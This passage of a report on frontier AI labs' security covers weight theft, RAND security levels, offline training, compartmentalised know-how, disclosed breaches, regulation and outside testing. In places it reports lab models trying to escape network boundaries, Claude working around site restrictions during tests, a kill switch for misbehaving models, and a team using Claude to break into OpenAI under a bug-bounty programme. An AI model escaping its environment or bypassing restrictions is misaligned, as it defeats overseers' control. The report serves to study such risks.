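The delay matters for weights too. In two and a half hours, a connection of 100 megabits a second carries about 112 gigabytes, or nearly 6 per cent of a two-terabyte model, while one capped at 1 megabit a second carries about one gigabyte. A cap gives slow responders more time, and the September timings suggest that they need it even when detection is quick.

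OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, through a central system called Control Room. The stop no longer depends on researchers building a way to halt the model into their own programs, and output from frontier models also stops if Control Room breaks down. This works against a misbehaving model but would not stop an intruder from copying files, because the files could leave without the model producing any output.

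The comparison with weight theft has limits. In all these cases a lab's own model was trying to get out, whereas a thief would have to get in first and then out again. The open environments were where models ran their tools, and these were not necessarily the machines that held the weights. Still, the cases are the best public evidence of how well labs keep a network closed, and they reflect poorly on the labs. The boundaries that failed depended on software settings, which somebody can get wrong without noticing, while a missing cable is easier to check. The failures therefore favour the physical separation that supporters of the second view want. However, no lab has published results from a physically separated network, so nobody outside the labs knows how often that separation fails.

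### Training offline since October

On 23 October, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The company now uses three barriers. Each task runs in a restricted environment with few permissions, a virtual machine separates it from the computer underneath, and a network and cloud boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers. The UK's test network showed that models are now good at finding gaps, so a boundary that survives their attempts has passed a fairly demanding test.

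Anthropic made a narrower change earlier that month, after finding that Claude had submitted real web forms and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company had cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Neither change amounts to an air gap. A cloud boundary is a set of rules that administrators can alter, so it is only as safe as the accounts and systems that control it. Hackers reportedly reached this control layer in the Air Force's Cloud One. An offline training cluster may still accept logins from the company's ordinary sign-in service, in which case a breach of that service would matter as much as before.

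In August OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Engineers had to review research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume, and a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to the new environment. The September stoppage, which covered different work, lasted another 11 days.

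Much of that was the cost of converting a lab while it was running, under pressure from an incident. A company that designed separation in from the start would presumably pay less. Monitoring costs more in the long run. OpenAI estimated in August that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored models. A lab whose boundary might have gaps needs monitoring as well as separation.

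OpenAI announced offline training about three months after the July incident, which is faster than the plans for SL5 suggest. Thiergart and colleagues allow six months just to switch on a system that a lab has already prepared. But OpenAI only took training offline, which is the easier part. The SL5 draft would also move researchers into guarded rooms, restrict the code that runs near the weights and cap the data that leaves. The burden of those steps is still a guess, because nobody has published an account of a lab working that way.

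The evidence so far suggests that a leading lab can train frontier models without a live internet connection and stay in business. Internal use is harder to separate because the model is most useful when it can reach the company's systems. A large public service can't run on a fully separated network.

### Know-how on the ordinary network

Even if a lab did all this perfectly, its research methods would still be in the chat, documents and code on the enterprise software it had moved the weights off. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that, for language models tested between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's worth of improvements could get about three times as much from the chips it already had.

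An output cap doesn't prevent this. A page of notes is about 3,000 bytes, which takes about a second to send even at the roughly 25 kilobits a second of RAND's SL4 example. Much of what a rival would want to know doesn't pass through a network at all. The experts consulted for the paper thought that, of its 44 attack routes, those involving people were highly feasible for every grade of attacker, including amateurs. A separate network wouldn't stop a researcher from saying too much in a conference talk or to a friend.

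Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, matched to RAND's five grades of attacker. The main idea is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that each person and system holds only part of it. The lowest two levels are good practice that most frontier labs may already follow. The third adds formal rules for classifying information, a programme to detect insider threats, network segmentation and checks on suppliers. They suggest that labs can start on these now and still be recognisable as companies.

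The top two levels would change how people work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of this might need government support and years of preparation. They expect security and productivity to conflict more sharply here than they do for weights. Protecting what hundreds of people know restricts how all of them talk to each other, not just how some of them handle a file.

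A lab can set up compartments in ordinary enterprise software, with separate workspaces and permissions, but this reduces contact between researchers. If 300 researchers share everything, one stolen account exposes all their work. Splitting them into ten closed groups of 30 cuts the exposure to about a tenth, but it also cuts the number of pairs of colleagues who can talk freely to about a tenth, from 44,850 to 4,350. Most useful conversations probably happen within small teams, so a lab that chose the groups sensibly would lose much less than these figures suggest. It would still lose chance remarks from other teams, and that loss is hard to estimate.

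AI models used at work could undo such compartments. A model that can read all of a company's chat and code has access to more of its know-how than any employee, so an intruder with one ordinary account could use the model to get information the account couldn't open. The lab would have to limit the model to information the person asking is allowed to see, and check that these limits held across every connected product.

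Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a lab may choose different levels for its weights and its know-how. Their example is a lab that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. A lab would have roughly this arrangement if it built an enclave and left everything else on well-run commercial products. This suits a lab that mainly worries about a dangerous model reaching someone who could never have trained one. It is less suitable if the lab's rival already has the chips and engineers to use stolen methods. The enclave would still protect some of the methods, because the weights can reveal part of how the lab produced them.

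## What security level the leading labs have reached, and who can check

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. The companies would therefore keep out most criminals but not hackers working for a capable state.

### The December reviews

The rating comes from two unnamed people whom the newspaper described as familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify it, and neither company had replied to Reuters when it published its summary, which appears in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*.

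*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) cites two former White House officials. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, said that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, the cybersecurity official who described the SolarWinds damage in 2021, said the labs could do much more and that somebody should require them to.

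"At or just below" differs slightly from Rosen's statement because it leaves room for one or both labs to meet SL3, which Rosen rules out. Neuberger talked about effort and spending, not levels. The public evidence for the labs' security level therefore comes from two anonymous people and Rosen, and it isn't clear how much of either company Rosen has seen from the inside.

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputes the reviews, saying RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, but an outside assessor can miss a gap as easily as a secret control. It also matters only for judging whether Anthropic meets SL3. Anthropic had already said in August that its protections did not cover states using new chains of zero-days, so access to its systems would be unlikely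 to raise the rating to SL4. There is less evidence about OpenAI.

Insiders may be the reason for putting Anthropic "just below" SL3, since SL3 covers them and Anthropic's own standard excludes sophisticated ones. If so, a review could place Anthropic below SL3 without finding fault in the controls it claims to have.

Rosen's proposals are close to the second view. According to Mehta, Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what staff can access. Mehta reports that Rosen accepts this could slow model development.

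The reviews became public two days after the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though officials added that the risk was not immediate or widespread. An intelligence agency would still strongly want a model that can make such discoveries. RAND's grades depend on how much a state is willing to spend, so the same defences could face OC4 operations one year and OC5 operations the next.

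### Why a level is hard to establish from outside

Labs have good reason to withhold details, as Anthropic did with its caveats on six of its ten controls, so outside readers must trust that the hidden part is no worse than the visible part. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi took the August report as moderately good news, assuming the company had not silently left out the worst.

Anthropic tried an unusual way around this problem by giving an instance of its model Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asking whether the draft report misrepresented or over-redacted what the company knew. After 24 minutes, the model called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but criticised a passage as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticism, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor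 chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No outsider has had that kind of access in so short a time. However, the review covered the risk from misaligned models, not weight security, and the reviewer was the company's own product. An AI reviewer that can read everything is also an attractive target for intruders.

Nobody certifies labs against RAND's security levels. Two honest assessors could rate the same lab differently if one checked it against RAND's list of security measures and the other judged whether it would withstand the attackers each level is meant to stop.

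A lab's security level depends on its least protected copy of the weights, because a thief needs only one. A lab may keep copies in its own research clusters and on the machines of several cloud suppliers. If nine copies have SL3 protections and a tenth has only SL2, the lab is at SL2 against anyone who knows about the tenth. An assessor would have to find every copy before rating the lab.

The December 2026 reviews describe weaknesses but no theft. The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has stolen a leading model, and that nine in ten such thefts would stay secret. Hearing of no case should lower the 30 per cent estimate only to about 28 per cent (0.27 ÷ 0.97).

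### What the labs have disclosed

Several breaches at the labs and their suppliers have become public. None involved a known theft of weights.

| Breach | What the intruders got | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal communications, 2023 | Information on how the company develops its technology | No report of access |
| Mixpanel, OpenAI's analytics supplier, 2025 | Contact details of some OpenAI customers | Intruder did not enter OpenAI's systems |
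| Mercor, a supplier of training data to US labs | Four terabytes of the supplier's data | No report of access |
| Anthropic's data-labelling contractors, 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview and other models | Not taken, according to Anthropic |
| Two OpenAI employees' devices, May 2026 | Some internal code and credentials | OpenAI found no evidence of access to its intellectual property |

The last column mostly repeats what the victims said about themselves, and a finding of "no evidence" depends on how good the logs were.

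The contractors' case is the most informative about self-assessment. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026, after the unauthorised route to its models had been open for several weeks. The same human feedback platforms had a wider problem. For eleven months, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the biological weapons filters and the logging on their traffic. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many of the vendors' checks would not have stopped the would-be weapon-makers Anthropic worries about.

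Anthropic's February risk report, published while the gap was open, did not cover the platforms as a source of risk, so a reader could have checked every claim in it and still missed the problem. In August the company wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar issues it didn't know about. Nobody reached the weights, but an assessor who relied on the company's own description of its systems would have had no reason to examine the platforms.

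In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They did so within a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao (2026) in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. OpenAI runs such programmes so that friendly researchers find flaws first. The break-in still casts some doubt on reviewers' placement of OpenAI near SL3, since a team of three is closer in size to RAND's OC2 attacker than to its ten-person OC3 group. It is not evidence about the security of the weights, because intruders can breach an outer system without getting near them.

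OpenAI and Anthropic are both recruiting people who know how states spy. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who spent almost 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, sits on its board. Anthropic has hired people from American intelligence to look for threats among its own employees. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), the source of these details, also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and screened-off areas in the company's offices.

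Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that people using false identities have already applied for jobs there and that it expects more of them. Hackers' tools have improved faster than public knowledge of spies' methods, so former intelligence officers may contribute more on bribery, blackmail and planted employees than on software. They can probably also judge privately how well their employer would withstand an OC4 operation. But they work for the company, and their duty to protect their old agencies' secrets limits what they can tell anyone else.

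### What the law asks

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased model weights. The law does not set a security level, so each company can choose its own practices. A company may redact details to protect its security if it explains the redaction and keeps the full text for five years.

SB 53 mainly holds companies accountable for what they publish. A developer that makes a materially false statement about following its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million, and the law protects employees responsible for safety who report certain dangers or violations. The state's attorney general enforces the law, but no inspector visits to check whether a developer's security matches its framework. The state would probably learn of a false claim from a whistleblower or after a breach.

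Its duty to report incidents has a large gap. Developers must tell the state's emergency office about unauthorised access to weights, or theft of them, only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign agency copied a model and quietly used it, that duty would not apply, at least at first.

The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for models that pose systemic risk and for the physical infrastructure behind them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. A late draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum goal. Under the final version, each company instead states which attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, and the company judges which others to expect. Companies that follow the code agree to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within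 five days, even if no one has been hurt.

The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and appoint independent experts, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. These powers make the Office the most obvious candidate for an outside checker with legal force. It is less clear whether its staff could recognise an SL4 defence, because much of what is known about top-level attacks is held by national intelligence agencies.

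The US government has acted case by case. *AI #176 Part 2*, by thezvi, reports that in July 2026 Sriram Krishnan, the departing White House adviser on AI, said President Trump would never support formal licensing, even as the White House used emergency powers to stall the most advanced models. Delaying a release can limit misuse by customers, but it does not protect the weights, which are on the lab's machines from the day training starts.

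### Proposals for checking

#### Outside testers with full access

On the day of the Financial Times report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to get access to developers' internal systems to assess models and safety measures. Such access would also address the company's complaint about RAND. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, can already demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but had not done so by August. That month Anthropic also planned an independent review by the evaluator METR, which would cover incidents involving its models' behaviour but not weight security.

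Full access makes testing much cheaper, because testers can start inside each layer and try to break the next without spending months getting past the first. They can also look for forgotten copies of the weights. Testers are limited mainly by how strong an attacker they can imitate. An OC3 operation costs up to $1 million. If a lab paid for ten and all failed, the true success rate of such operations could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). An OC5 operation costs up to $1 billion, so nobody will run even one as a test.

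Testers also create risk. Their notes would describe the lab's weak points, and the smaller company holding them may have worse security than the lab. Partners can also make mistakes, as when a misunderstanding with a testing firm left some of Anthropic's evaluations online. A tester that the lab chooses and pays also has a reason to keep the lab happy.

#### Classified government testing

Only the agencies that carry out state operations know first-hand what the top grades can do. Rosen argues that labs would benefit from classified threat assessments and the government's specialist skills. Anthropic has proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

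A testing agency for AI labs would get much less feedback on whether its standards worked than aircraft regulators do. Investigators can study a crash and change the rules afterwards, but the theft of a model may leave no trace. The public would learn only the agency's verdict. An agency that found a flaw in a lab's commercial software might also want to keep the flaw secret for use in its own operations, which would leave the lab and everyone else who uses the software exposed.

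The government's own networks are another worry. The day the reviews came out, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to get into several agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Reuters could not verify this report either, and China has historically denied such accusations. If the report is right, a central government file on the weaknesses of every leading lab would be at least as attractive a target as any one lab.

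#### Mandatory levels

Neuberger's remark that the labs should "be required to do a lot more" suggests a legal minimum for security. Such a minimum would reduce the competitive disadvantage of spending heavily on security and give testers a definite standard to test against.

It is hard to choose which level to require. Both labs could reach SL3, and requiring it would fix gaps like the one at the labelling vendors, but it isn't designed to stop state hackers like those who prompted the December warnings and would do little against them. SL4 would address that threat, but it would also require hardware caps and dedicated machines that no lab is publicly known to have around all its weights. A public service with hundreds of millions of users could hardly run under RAND's example of a cap. A government that mandated SL4 at once would have to enforce it against companies that couldn't comply,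 or exempt the very models it was worried about.

A law that copied RAND's lists would also become outdated, since AI is giving weaker attackers abilities that the 2024 lists attributed only to stronger ones. A law that only required labs to stop a given grade of attacker would stay current, but it would need a trusted judge of whether they did. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the SL5 Task Force, made a similar complaint about OpenAI's proposal for federal rules in June 2026. The proposal specified the part that overrides state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. In the institute's view, most of what such a regime needs to work does not exist yet, and policymakers would have to build much of it.
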